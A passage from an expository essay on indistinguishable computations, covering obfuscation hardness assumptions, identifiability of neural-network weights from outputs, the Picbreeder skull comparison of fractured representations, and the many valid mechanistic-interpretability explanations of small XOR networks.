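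- **SXDH** concerns two groups of numbers or points, linked by a special map. In either group, given gˣ and gʸ for secret x and y, an attacker cannot distinguish gˣʸ from a random element. In practice the groups come from elliptic curves.
- **LWE** (learning with errors) is the assumption that the results of linear equations in secret numbers look random if each result contains a small error.
- **LPN** (learning parity with noise) is similar, but only a small share of the results contain errors, and those errors can be of any size.
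- **A local pseudorandom generator** stretches n random bits into n^(1+τ) bits that look random, for some τ > 0, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

The proof assumes that these problems are subexponentially hard, meaning that for some constant c > 0, attacks that run in time 2^(λ^c) fail, where λ is the security parameter. The constant can be very small, so an attack that merely beats exponential time does not refute the assumption.

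The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in autumn 2026 applies directly to the local generator, because each output bit is a constraint on a few of the n unknown input bits. According to the blog *Computational Complexity*, the algorithm takes time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), up to a polynomial factor. For large n, that exponent is greater than n raised to any fixed power below 1, so the algorithm does not break the assumption. Subexponential algorithms for all NP problems would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), and the new algorithm is far slower than that.

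kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that Akshima, Kiltz and other researchers in Bochum published a subexponential algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves in late October. Solving that problem breaks SXDH, but the algorithm refutes the subexponential assumption only if its running time is far enough below exponential. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) uses a theorem from preprints on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. The theorem gives a running time of 2^O(N/√log N) for a problem encoded as a network with N connections. An attack with that running time would still be too slow to refute the subexponential assumption.

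*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) describes unconfirmed speculation that a better attack has reduced the security of an N-bit elliptic-curve key from N/2 to N/3 bits. A 256-bit key would then have about 85 bits of security instead of 128. An attack that takes 2^(N/3) steps is still exponential, so SXDH would still hold in larger groups. A large quantum computer would break SXDH, because it could compute discrete logarithms efficiently with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm.

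Recent findings on LWE are mostly good for the construction. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but Jain and colleagues use LWE without that structure. For unstructured lattices, Anthropic reported no better attack, classical or quantum, and some of its results strengthen the theory behind them. But the assessment concerns mainstream cryptosystems, and the obfuscator needs LWE to stay hard with much smaller errors relative to the size of the numbers. None of these results is an attack on LPN, for which the best known attacks were already subexponential in 2020. The four assumptions remain unbroken by ordinary computers, though nobody has proved any of them.

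### Why a short proof of equivalence helps

The need for subexponential hardness comes from the usual security proof for obfuscators, which goes from C₁ to C₂ through a series of intermediate programs. The i-th program uses C₂ on the first i inputs and C₁ on the rest. Neighbouring programs differ only in which circuit handles one input, and both circuits give the same output on that input, so an attacker can gain only a tiny advantage at each step.

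With n input bits there are 2ⁿ steps, and the tiny advantages add up. If each is at most 2^(−λ^c), the parameter λ must be greater than n^(1/c) to keep the total below 1. For 64 input bits and c = ½, λ must be greater than 4,096. For a Turing machine that accepts inputs of every length, no fixed λ is large enough.

A short proof that C₁ and C₂ are equivalent offers a quicker route. For the XOR circuits, three rewriting steps are enough:

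1. (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) becomes (a OR b) AND (NOT a OR NOT b).
2. Multiplying out gives (a AND NOT a) OR (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a) OR (b AND NOT b).
3. The first and last terms are always 0, which leaves (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b).

A chain that computes the XOR of 32 bits has 31 such blocks, so 93 steps turn one chain into the other, while checking every input takes more than four billion. In 2022 Zhengzhong Jin and Abhishek Jain showed how to build obfuscators whose security proofs follow the steps of an equivalence proof instead of going through every input, so the loss of security no longer grows with 2ⁿ. Their method also covers some pairs of Turing machines with inputs of unlimited length, if a single proof in a suitable formal system shows that the machines give the same output on inputs of every length.

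Some equivalent pairs probably have no short proof of equivalence, because short proofs for every pair would again imply that NP equals coNP. The guarantee is therefore best for circuits whose differences can be explained briefly, such as the two adders.

### Deliberate hiding and ordinary complexity

In theory, obfuscating a circuit increases its size only polynomially. In practice, the mainstream constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, according to *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Vitalik, 2026). A newer design, diamond iO, is much faster but still infeasible, and it depends on less tested assumptions.

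If the four assumptions hold, no efficient procedure can take an arbitrary obfuscated circuit and recover its original design. A procedure that found the carries of a ripple-carry adder in an obfuscated ripple-carry adder would have to find them just as often in an obfuscated Kogge–Stone adder, because otherwise it could tell the two apart. More computing power or better-chosen interventions would not help as long as the procedure stays efficient, but extra information could. Someone who kept the original circuit and a record of the obfuscator's random choices could rerun the obfuscator and show that it produces exactly this obfuscated circuit.

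These theorems don't imply that ordinary programs or trained neural networks hide their methods. They cover circuits whose workings an obfuscator has deliberately encrypted with secret random choices, not circuits that come from engineering or training. A simple test may reveal the method of code that confuses a human reader, even if, as Barak and colleagues joke, unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs. Finding out whether a particular kind of system can be read requires studying that kind of system.

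## Neural networks with the same outputs: when the weights are determined

Anyone who has a trained neural network's file can read its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each neuron affects the next. For some simple networks, mathematicians have proved that the outputs alone determine the weights, apart from a few relabellings that don't change the outputs. These proofs apply only under strict conditions. Two networks that draw the same picture of a skull don't meet those conditions, and they are organised very differently inside.

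### Forty-eight settings for one function

Take a network with one hidden layer, a single row of neurons between the inputs and the output. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds a number called its bias, and applies a fixed curve to the result. Here the curve is tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons' values plus a constant. With one input x and h neurons, the network computes

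f(x) = c + v₁ tanh(w₁x + b₁) + … + vₕ tanh(wₕx + bₕ)

Swapping two neurons together with their weights only reorders the sum, and h neurons have h! possible orders. We can also reverse the signs of a neuron's weights and bias, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For example, 3 tanh(2x − 6) is the same function as −3 tanh(−2x + 6). Each neuron has two versions, so 2ʰ · h! settings of the weights give the same function. Three neurons have 8 · 6 = 48 settings, and ten have about 3.7 billion.

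Flipping a neuron negates its output, so treating the flip as relabelling is a choice, as it was with changes of basis for matrix schemes. The choice is a minor one here, because each neuron still clearly corresponds to one neuron in the other network.

### Why nothing else can change

In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that there are no other ways to change the weights of such a network without changing its function, as long as the network is irreducible. This means that:

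- no neuron has an outgoing weight of zero
- no neuron has only zeros as incoming weights, which would make its value constant
- no two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones.

Each condition excludes a kind of redundancy. If two identical neurons have outgoing weights 2 and 3, we could change these to 4 and 1, or replace both neurons with one whose outgoing weight is 5, without changing the output. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) restates a companion result that a tanh network with one hidden layer and one output is irreducible exactly when no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function.

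Complex numbers offer a short way to see why the theorem holds. On the real line, tanh stays between −1 and 1, but tanh(iy) = i tan(y), which becomes infinite at y = π/2. A neuron tanh(wx + b) therefore has infinite values, called poles, at the complex inputs

x = −b/w ± iπ/(2w), −b/w ± 3iπ/(2w), …

These poles form a vertical column through the point −b/w, and their spacing determines the size of w. For 3 tanh(2x − 6), the column passes through 3 and the nearest poles are π/4 away from the real line. The outgoing weight then follows from how fast the function grows near a pole.

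A network's values on the real line determine its values at complex inputs too, so two networks with the same outputs have the same poles. Poles from different neurons might cancel, but the pole nearest the real line in each column always remains. It belongs to the neuron with the largest w (ignoring its sign), and no other neuron has a pole there, because irreducibility forbids two neurons with the same column and the same size of w. We can read off that neuron's weights, subtract the neuron and repeat until only the constant is left. The poles don't determine the order of the neurons or their signs, which are the only freedoms that remain. With several inputs, we can apply the argument along straight lines through the input space.

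The theorem assumes that both networks are irreducible, have one hidden layer of tanh neurons, and agree exactly on all real inputs. Networks that are only known to give the correct answers for the four XOR inputs can have very different weights.

### Deeper networks

Charles Fefferman extended the result to any number of layers. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, by Fefferman and Markel, sketches the proof, which also uses the poles. Near a pole of a neuron in the first layer, the input to a neuron in the second layer grows without limit and takes infinitely many of the values at which tanh is infinite. The second neuron's poles therefore cluster around each pole of the first. Poles from a third layer cluster around those of the second.

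This crowding shows how many layers the network has. If we start with all the points where the function breaks down, keep only those that others crowd around, and repeat until none remain, the number of rounds is the number of layers. Fefferman and Markel give the example of a network whose output has three kinds of singular points, so it has two hidden layers and an output layer. The poles approach the larger singularities in spiral arms, and the number of arms shows that the first hidden layer has two neurons and the second has three. By the earlier formula, this network has 8 · 48 = 384 equivalent settings.

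So someone who knows the outputs exactly doesn't need to know the depth or width beforehand, only that the network is an ordinary layered one with tanh neurons. But Fefferman's conditions are stricter than Sussmann's. All weights and biases must be non-zero, and the biases in a layer must differ in absolute value. The ratio of the weights from one neuron to any two neurons in the next layer also must not be a simple fraction. Otherwise two sets of poles could merge into one, just as the odd and even numbers together form a single evenly spaced set.

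Randomly chosen weights meet these conditions, but a network with missing connections does not, because a missing connection is a weight of zero. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) later established exactly which tanh networks are identifiable up to order and signs, meaning that their outputs determine everything else about them.

### ReLU networks

According to *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019), the exact conditions may depend on fine details of the curve. They do change for ReLU, a common alternative to tanh that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. Flipping signs no longer preserves the network's outputs, but scaling does. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its value, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Every ReLU network therefore has infinitely many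 equivalent settings of its weights and biases. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) lists scaling and reordering neurons as the two classical symmetries.

There can be others. For every x,

x = 1 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) = 2 + ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x)

Both formulas describe networks with two hidden neurons. A single neuron can't compute this function, because its value is constant on one side of its bend. Yet scaling and reordering the neurons can't turn one network into the other, since one has its bends at 1 and the other at 2. The bends cancel in the output, so their positions can't be recovered from the function. Unlike a tanh network, a ReLU network can be as small as possible for its function and still not be identifiable.

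Researchers call such extra freedoms hidden symmetries. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert showed in 2020 that if a network's layers never get wider, some settings of its weights have no hidden symmetries. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved the same for networks in which no layer is narrower than the input. In their estimates, the chance that a random network has no hidden symmetries fell towards zero as networks got deeper and rose towards one as they got wider or had more inputs.

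David Rolnick and Konrad Kording developed a practical method for recovering a ReLU network's weights from its outputs. A ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces that meet along creases, where some neuron switches on or off. The crease from a first-layer neuron runs straight across the input space, while one from a later layer can bend where it crosses a crease from an earlier layer. Their method finds the creases and uses where they bend to work out the layers and then the weights, up to scaling and reordering. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) builds on their framework. A network design that admits identifiable weights can also have weight settings that are not identifiable, such as any in which a neuron never switches on.

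Checking a network layer by layer is also not enough to show that it is identifiable. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not.

### Two networks that draw one skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. It showed a user 15 images at a time, the user chose favourites, and the site produced variations on them. Each image came from a small neural network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its hue, saturation and brightness, so the picture shows the network's whole function. One can also draw a picture for any neuron inside the network by plotting its value at every position.

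In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to copy a skull image that Picbreeder users had bred. They used gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

The bred network had irregular wiring, because Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, adds neurons and connections as it goes. Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train a network with that wiring. So Kumar and colleagues rewrote the bred network as a stack of layers without changing its computation. Where a connection had skipped layers, they added neurons that pass its value along unchanged. The second network has the same layers and the same mix of neuron types, including sine waves and bell curves, but it started from random weights. It trained for 100,000 steps on every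 pixel of a 256 × 256 image, and Kumar and colleagues call the resulting skull "effectively identical" to the original.

The two networks' neuron pictures look very different. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network has only 24 distinct neuron pictures. The trained network's neurons mostly show lopsided patches with fine, irregular patterns, and the two halves of the skull match only in the output.

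Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network uses separate mechanisms for things that could share one, such as the two sides of a face, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesize that training for a fixed objective tends to produce such representations. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, and the bred skull comes close to one.

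### Sweeping a single weight

To see what a weight does, Kumar and colleagues swept it through a range of values while keeping the others fixed. This is like an intervention, but it changes the network itself and so affects every pixel. In the bred skull, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In a bred apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Sweeping a weight in the trained skull warps the image and usually breaks its symmetry. In the trained apple, the sweep that changes the apple's size also changes the stem.

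The printed examples were chosen to show both networks at their best, and all the other sweeps were also published. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) quantified the comparison in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They changed each non-zero weight slightly and had an AI model that can interpret images judge whether the picture still showed the right object.

| Share of weights that pass | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
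|---|---|---|---|
| Bred on Picbreeder | 63% | 86% | 57% |
| Trained, then pruned by any of three standard methods | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained, then pruned by removing near-duplicate neurons (best result) | 18% | 28% | 24% |

The gap is large, but the bred networks aren't perfectly organised either. More than a third of the weights in the bred skull network fail the test.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network has tidy features spread across several neurons, which nobody would see by looking at single neurons. They recombined the neurons of each layer using principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in which values vary, and the pictures became slightly more orderly. They also varied the weights along random combinations instead of one at a time, which does not favour any choice of axes. The bred skull again changed sensibly, while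 the trained one became distorted. These tests don't cover every way of recombining the neurons, but they make it much less plausible that the trained network has such hidden features.

### Why the theorems don't apply

If the two skull networks met the conditions of a uniqueness theorem, they could differ only by relabelling. They fail several of the conditions, and exact equality may be the most important. Gradient descent reduces the error but normally leaves some, and tiny errors in the output are compatible with large differences in the weights. Compare two irreducible tanh networks:

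- 5 tanh(x + 0.1) − 5 tanh(x − 0.1)
- 50 tanh(x + 0.01) − 50 tanh(x − 0.01)

The two networks' outputs never differ by more than about 0.0033, which is less than one level of brightness in an ordinary image with 256 levels. But the outgoing weights of one network are ten times those of the other, and the networks respond differently to a sweep. Raising one outgoing weight by 5 per cent changes the output by up to 0.25 in the network with small weights and by up to 2.5 in the other. Sussmann's theorem guarantees that the two functions differ somewhere, but it sets no minimum for the difference.

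Some types of neuron allow other changes to the weights that leave the output the same. A neuron that applies a sine wave gives the same value if its bias changes by 2π. Neurons that pass values along unchanged allow even more changes. If two of them carry the values p and q, they could carry p + q and q instead, and the next layer could undo the change by subtracting. Even exactly equal outputs would therefore not determine all the weights of the skull network. The trained networks also contain neurons that closely resemble others in their layer. Do and colleagues reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 by removing such neurons, with some retraining along the way. Kumar and colleagues also trained and compared the networks on a finite grid of pixels, and two functions can agree on a grid but differ between its points.

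*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) treats the fractured entangled representation as a case where networks are equivalent in their observed outputs but not under intervention. The two XOR circuits were a small example of this, except that their outputs agreed exactly.

### Whether the difference affects learning

Kumar and colleagues argue that a fractured network will generalise worse and learn new things less easily. Learning changes a network's weights in small steps. Small changes to the weights of the bred skull network produce skulls with wider mouths or closed eyes, while small changes to the trained one mostly produce broken skulls. If a network has learned the same skill several times, further training may also improve one copy without improving the rest.

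As evidence that this happens in language models, Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. They point out that its addition may have become unified, or that it may simply have seen enough examples to cover more separate cases; its outputs are consistent with both explanations.

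The skull experiment does not directly test the claim about learning. Both networks already produce the whole picture, so there are no new pixels to generalise to, and neither network went on to learn a second picture. Sweeps show the pictures that nearby weights produce, but training changes many weights at once and might avoid the weights that produce broken skulls.

The comparison may also favour the bred network. Picbreeder users saw variations on an image and kept the ones they liked, so networks that changed in pleasing ways had more descendants. In effect, people selected the skull for the property that a sweep measures, whereas its copy was trained only to match pixels. The difference is still real, but this suggests that it comes from what each process selected for rather than from gradient descent itself.

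Earlier work with NEAT supports this. Woolley and Stanley studied evolution toward a fixed target in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. According to Kumar and colleagues, the networks that NEAT evolved to match given Picbreeder images had many more neurons and connections than the originals. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) recreates Picbreeder with AI agents instead of human users. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a skull image that the agents bred changes smoothly when its internal representation is disturbed, and that representation is less fractured than the one behind a skull produced directly by gradient descent.

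Gradient descent can produce tidier networks under the right conditions. Do and colleagues kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset the weights on its connections, retrained it and got partly symmetric neurons. They also found that the best network depth depends on the picture.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead. They added a small helper network to compress and then reconstruct the values of the main network's neurons, and penalised the main network for values the helper could not reconstruct. In successful runs, networks trained to draw a butterfly developed more symmetric neurons, though the results varied with the starting weights and the butterfly's body was slightly less accurate. Two of the researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the skull comparison.

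Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether the penalty helps with learning. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on half of the 9,312 problems in division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic that wraps around at 97. Networks often memorise such problems long before they can solve new ones. The median network took 98,000 training steps to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the other half without the helper, and 8,000 with the best version of it.

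This is the best evidence so far that encouraging regular representations speeds up generalisation, but it does not show that regularity is the cause. In one version of the experiment, a helper with fixed random weights, which had learned nothing about regularity, still cut the time to 33,000 steps. Some of the gain may therefore come from forcing the network's values into fewer dimensions. Lehman and Stanley have announced a study that would test the claim about further learning more directly, by checking whether networks with unified representations forget less when they learn something new.

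Researchers disagree about whether large language models are fractured in this way. Sheppard and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata's 2026 essay *Neural networks are already clean* for the view that representations are easier to understand than researchers had thought. They also acknowledge that language models have orderly internal structures for counting, colours and the days of the week. As evidence of fracture, they cite an 18.3 per cent drop in GPT-5's ability to follow instructions after changes to a prompt that didn't affect its meaning. They suggest that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones where data is scarce. This would fit both sets of observations, but unreliable answers alone can't confirm it, because a network with a unified mechanism can also make mistakes.

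## A small XOR network with thousands of valid explanations

The two skull networks have different weights, so it is not surprising that they work differently, but even a single network with fixed weights can have many explanations. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network on XOR and exhaustively searched it for explanations. Tens of thousands met the standards of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks.

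### Two ways to search

The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, which makes 18 connections. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to keep some of these connections and remove the rest, so a computer can check them all. In a large network, a search covers only a tiny share of the possibilities, and a researcher who finds one good explanation may never find the others.

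Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies. "Where-then-what" first finds a circuit that behaves like the whole network and then interprets it. "What-then-where" first proposes an algorithm and then looks for the neurons that carry it out.

Both are easier to follow in a simpler network. This one is hand-made and has a single hidden layer of four ReLU neurons:

- p = ReLU(a + b)
- q = ReLU(a + b − 1)
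- r = ReLU(a − b)
- s = ReLU(b − a)

It outputs 1 if p − 2q + r + s is greater than ½, and 0 otherwise.

| a | b | p | q | r | s | p − 2q + r + s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Where-then-what removes some neurons, here by setting them to 0, and measures the circuit error. This is the share of inputs on which the remaining network circuit and the full network give different outputs. With only p and r kept, the network circuit is wrong on one of the four inputs, (1, 1), so its circuit error is 25 per cent. With only p and q kept, it is right on all four, so this network circuit is perfect, or faithful in the strictest sense.

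Next, we read the neurons' numbers as logical values. A positive p means at least one bit is 1, and a positive q means both are. The output is then (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), which is the not-both circuit for XOR.

A researcher using what-then-where would start from the not-both circuit and guess, for example, that p carries "a OR b" and q carries "a AND b". An interchange intervention tests this guess by copying a neuron's value from a run on one input into a run on another. On (1, 1), q is 1. Pasting that value into a run on (0, 1) changes the sum from 2 to 0, so the output flips from 1 to 0. The algorithm also outputs 0 after the same swap, which sets "a AND b" to 1 and leaves "a OR b" at 1.

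The network and the algorithm don't always agree. If we copy p from (0, 0) into the run on (0, 1), the algorithm predicts 0, because "a OR b" is now 0. But s is still 1, so the sum is 1 and the network outputs 1. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree, so this disagreement puts it below 100 per cent.

### Forty-five thousand descriptions of one network

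Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in their XOR network. Each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. With the other strategy, they tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 minimal mappings with perfect interchange accuracy. A mapping is minimal if it uses no unnecessary neurons.

The median number of explanations rose with network width, from 38 in the narrowest networks tested to 910,000 in the widest for where-then-what, and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Training a network on several logic gates at once tended to lower the counts, but more than one explanation remained. The problem also occurs beyond XOR, as the search found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a network that classifies handwritten digits.

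*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a paper at an ICLR 2026 workshop, varied the training of small networks on Boolean tasks to see when the extra explanations appear. Wider hidden layers again produced many more. Task complexity strongly predicted uniqueness, while methods that push a network towards using fewer or less overlapping parts were only weakly related to it. With simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had increasingly redundant circuits, so a long list of explanations can describe a network that computes its output in only one way.

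Some of the explanations may not reflect anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper by Méloux and others, reports that exhaustive searches also find many incompatible explanations in networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that seemed to detect social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends running every analysis on randomised networks as well. In one such comparison, a standard method for predicting a film review's sentiment from the internal activations of the language model BERT did better than guessing at every layer, but its results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those it produced on random versions of BERT.

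### Real rivals and redundant cuts

The figure of 45,543 counts descriptions that pass the tests, and many of them can describe the same method. In the hand-made network, six of the 16 possible sets of neurons reproduce all four answers: {p, q}, {r, s}, {p, q, r}, {p, q, s}, {q, r, s} and the full set. The last four only add dispensable neurons to one of the first two. The two real candidates are therefore {p, q}, which uses the not-both design, and {r, s}, which uses the two-case design, with one neuron for "a alone" and another for "b alone".

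A circuit can also have many interpretations. We can read p as "a OR b" when it is positive, or as "neither" when it is zero, and adjust the next step to match. These interpretations restate each other, but if we count such flips separately, a circuit with six hidden neurons has 2⁶ = 64 versions of every interpretation.

Other readings make different predictions, but only for internal states that no input produces. For example, the last step of the not-both half could be read as "(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)" or as the XOR of the same two signals. These differ only when "a AND b" is 1 and "a OR b" is 0. An interchange intervention can create this state by taking p from (0, 0) and q from (1, 1). The sum p − 2q is then −2 and the output is 0, so the AND NOT reading is correct, since XOR would give 1. The ripple-carry adder had the same ambiguity in its carry gates.

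A useful total would count restatements of the same explanation once, as mathematicians did with matrix schemes before they compared counts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* works on a definition that would determine whether two models share an interpretation without anyone having to write it down. Merging restatements would shrink the XOR totals, probably by a lot, but it seems unlikely to leave only one explanation, since Méloux and colleagues found that several different algorithms can pass the interchange test on one network. In language models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reported multiple circuits that were functionally interchangeable, while those in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not.

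Whether real rivals contradict each other depends on what they claim. "p and q are enough to compute XOR" and "r and s are enough to compute XOR" are both true of the hand-made network. The stronger claim that the network works only by the not-both method implies that removing p should break it, but the network still works without p. If the network worked only by the two-case method, removing q should do no harm, but it makes the answer on (1, 1) wrong. Both stronger claims are false because the network runs the two methods side by side and adds the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the philosophers' term "overdetermination" for cases where several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour.

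### Trying to break the tie

In 2026 a series of blog posts, "Which Circuit is it?", tried to find the best explanation of a similar network, with two hidden layers of two tanh neurons each. Several sets of neurons gave the correct XOR output for all four inputs. Looking for the set with the fewest connections did not leave a single answer, because some sets had the same number of connections in different places.

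The experimenters focused on two leading candidates, numbered 34 and 44. When they added noise to the inputs, network circuit 34 matched the full network's yes-or-no answers more often, but near (0, 0) its output before rounding to 0 or 1 seemed to follow the full network less closely. They then tried inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10), for which the answer should still be 1. Neither test clearly favored one candidate.

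The full network in these tests was trained on noisy inputs. In another network, trained almost without noise, the candidates differed more, but their rankings conflicted because number 44 performed better than number 47 on noisy inputs and worse on inputs outside the training range. Some network circuits even gave more correct answers than the full network on noisy inputs. This doesn't make them better explanations, since an explanation of a network should reproduce its mistakes too.

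Conflicting rankings are what one would expect if a network combines two methods. The halves of the hand-made network agree on the four XOR inputs and disagree elsewhere:

| Input | p and q only | r and s only | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 10) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The not-both half correctly predicts the full network on the first input, and the two-case half does so on the second. Testing more inputs of both kinds would only confirm that each half sometimes predicts the network correctly.

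Interventions distinguished the candidates somewhat better. When the experimenters set neurons that a candidate shares with the full network to values that occur in normal runs, candidate 34 followed the full network a little more closely than candidate 44. With extreme values, most candidates passed, probably because tanh flattens out and hides the differences. Changing neurons outside the candidates had little effect with normal values but made all the candidates fail with extreme ones, so the neurons that an explanation leaves out can still affect the behaviour it is meant to explain.

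The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats a candidate as one component and the rest of the network as its surroundings, and swaps them between runs on two inputs. This gives four scores:

- Sufficiency: the component from the first run restores the first answer in the surroundings of the second.
- Necessity: replacing the component destroys the first answer.
- Completeness: the surroundings from the first run cannot restore the first answer without the component.
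- Independence: replacing the surroundings leaves the first answer intact.

Several candidates had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Number 34 alone had the highest scores for completeness and independence, so the deciding evidence came from the neurons outside it. But number 34 is a set of neurons. There are several ways to choose the connections between them, and the leading choices all scored the same.

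This is one small network, and number 34 won on a combination of scores that someone else might weigh differently. The experimenters' failure to choose between the last few candidates is more informative than that win, because they knew the task exactly and could list every candidate.

### Whether smaller or stricter explanations are unique

Preferring the smallest explanation removes redundant cuts, but truly different explanations can be equally small. For example, the two halves of the hand-made network each have two neurons and the same number of connections. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case with two minimal explanations that are mirror images, so any rule that respects the symmetry must rank them equally. Méloux and colleagues also found many incompatible circuits when they required both faithfulness and minimality.

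Causal abstraction is a stricter test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not by itself locate each variable in the network. To do that, researchers use constructive causal abstraction, which assigns each variable a separate set of neurons.

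In the hand-made network, assigning "a OR b" to p alone failed, but assigning it to p, r and s together, and "a AND b" to q, passes this test. The sum p + r + s is 0 if both bits are 0 and 2 otherwise, so it encodes "a OR b", and every interchange intervention gives the predicted output. The two-case method fails the test with any assignment. The neuron p is active on both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so we can't assign it to "a alone" or "b alone". If we assign it to neither, it keeps the output at 1 in a run on (0, 1) even when we set both variables to 0.

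The strict test selects only one of two methods, even though the network contains both in equal measure. The selected explanation is correct, and anyone who wants to control the network through "a OR b" and "a AND b" can rely on it. But it groups r and s with p, so it doesn't show that r and s can compute XOR by themselves. Whether an explanation is unique under a test depends on which groups of neurons the test treats as units.

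### When any algorithm fits any network

Trained networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers usually transform a layer's values before dividing them into parts. Most of them allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this limit, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it the test is empty. If any reversible transformation is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that performs the task, with perfect interchange accuracy. The theorem has five conditions:

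- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer retains enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some setting of its neurons that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in their proper order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. The second ensures that a layer's values identify the input, so a complicated enough map can look up the input and attach whatever intermediate result the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, the map must produce layer values that make the network give the output the algorithm predicts, and the third condition guarantees that such values exist. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm's computation itself, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting.

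Their experiments show that such maps can also be learned in practice. The task was to read a sentence in which one person gives something to another and name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on language models from the Pythia family that still had random weights and could not do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on a fully trained model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own. This suggests that linear maps are a better guide to what a model has learned, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. Some networks also seem to store information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss that information.

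The maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when the sentences contained only names that were not in their training data. This is a warning sign, because a map that captured the model's own method should not depend on particular names.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) bases a reply on this point. It compares the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive definition, almost any physical system implements almost any program. The paper accepts that a network implements every algorithm that some map fits, because the map gives control over the network, but it denies that every such algorithm explains the network. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child has a general method, it should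 still work when arrows replace the faces. An algorithm that fits only through an elaborate map gives no reason to expect this.

This reply seems right, but restricting the maps doesn't make the explanation unique, though the test means little without it. Prediction on new inputs can expose an artificial map. But the "Which Circuit is it?" experiments involved no artificial maps, and prediction on new inputs still did not show which candidate was right. The XOR counts don't depend on unrestricted maps either, since nobody could list them all.

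### Does there have to be one explanation?

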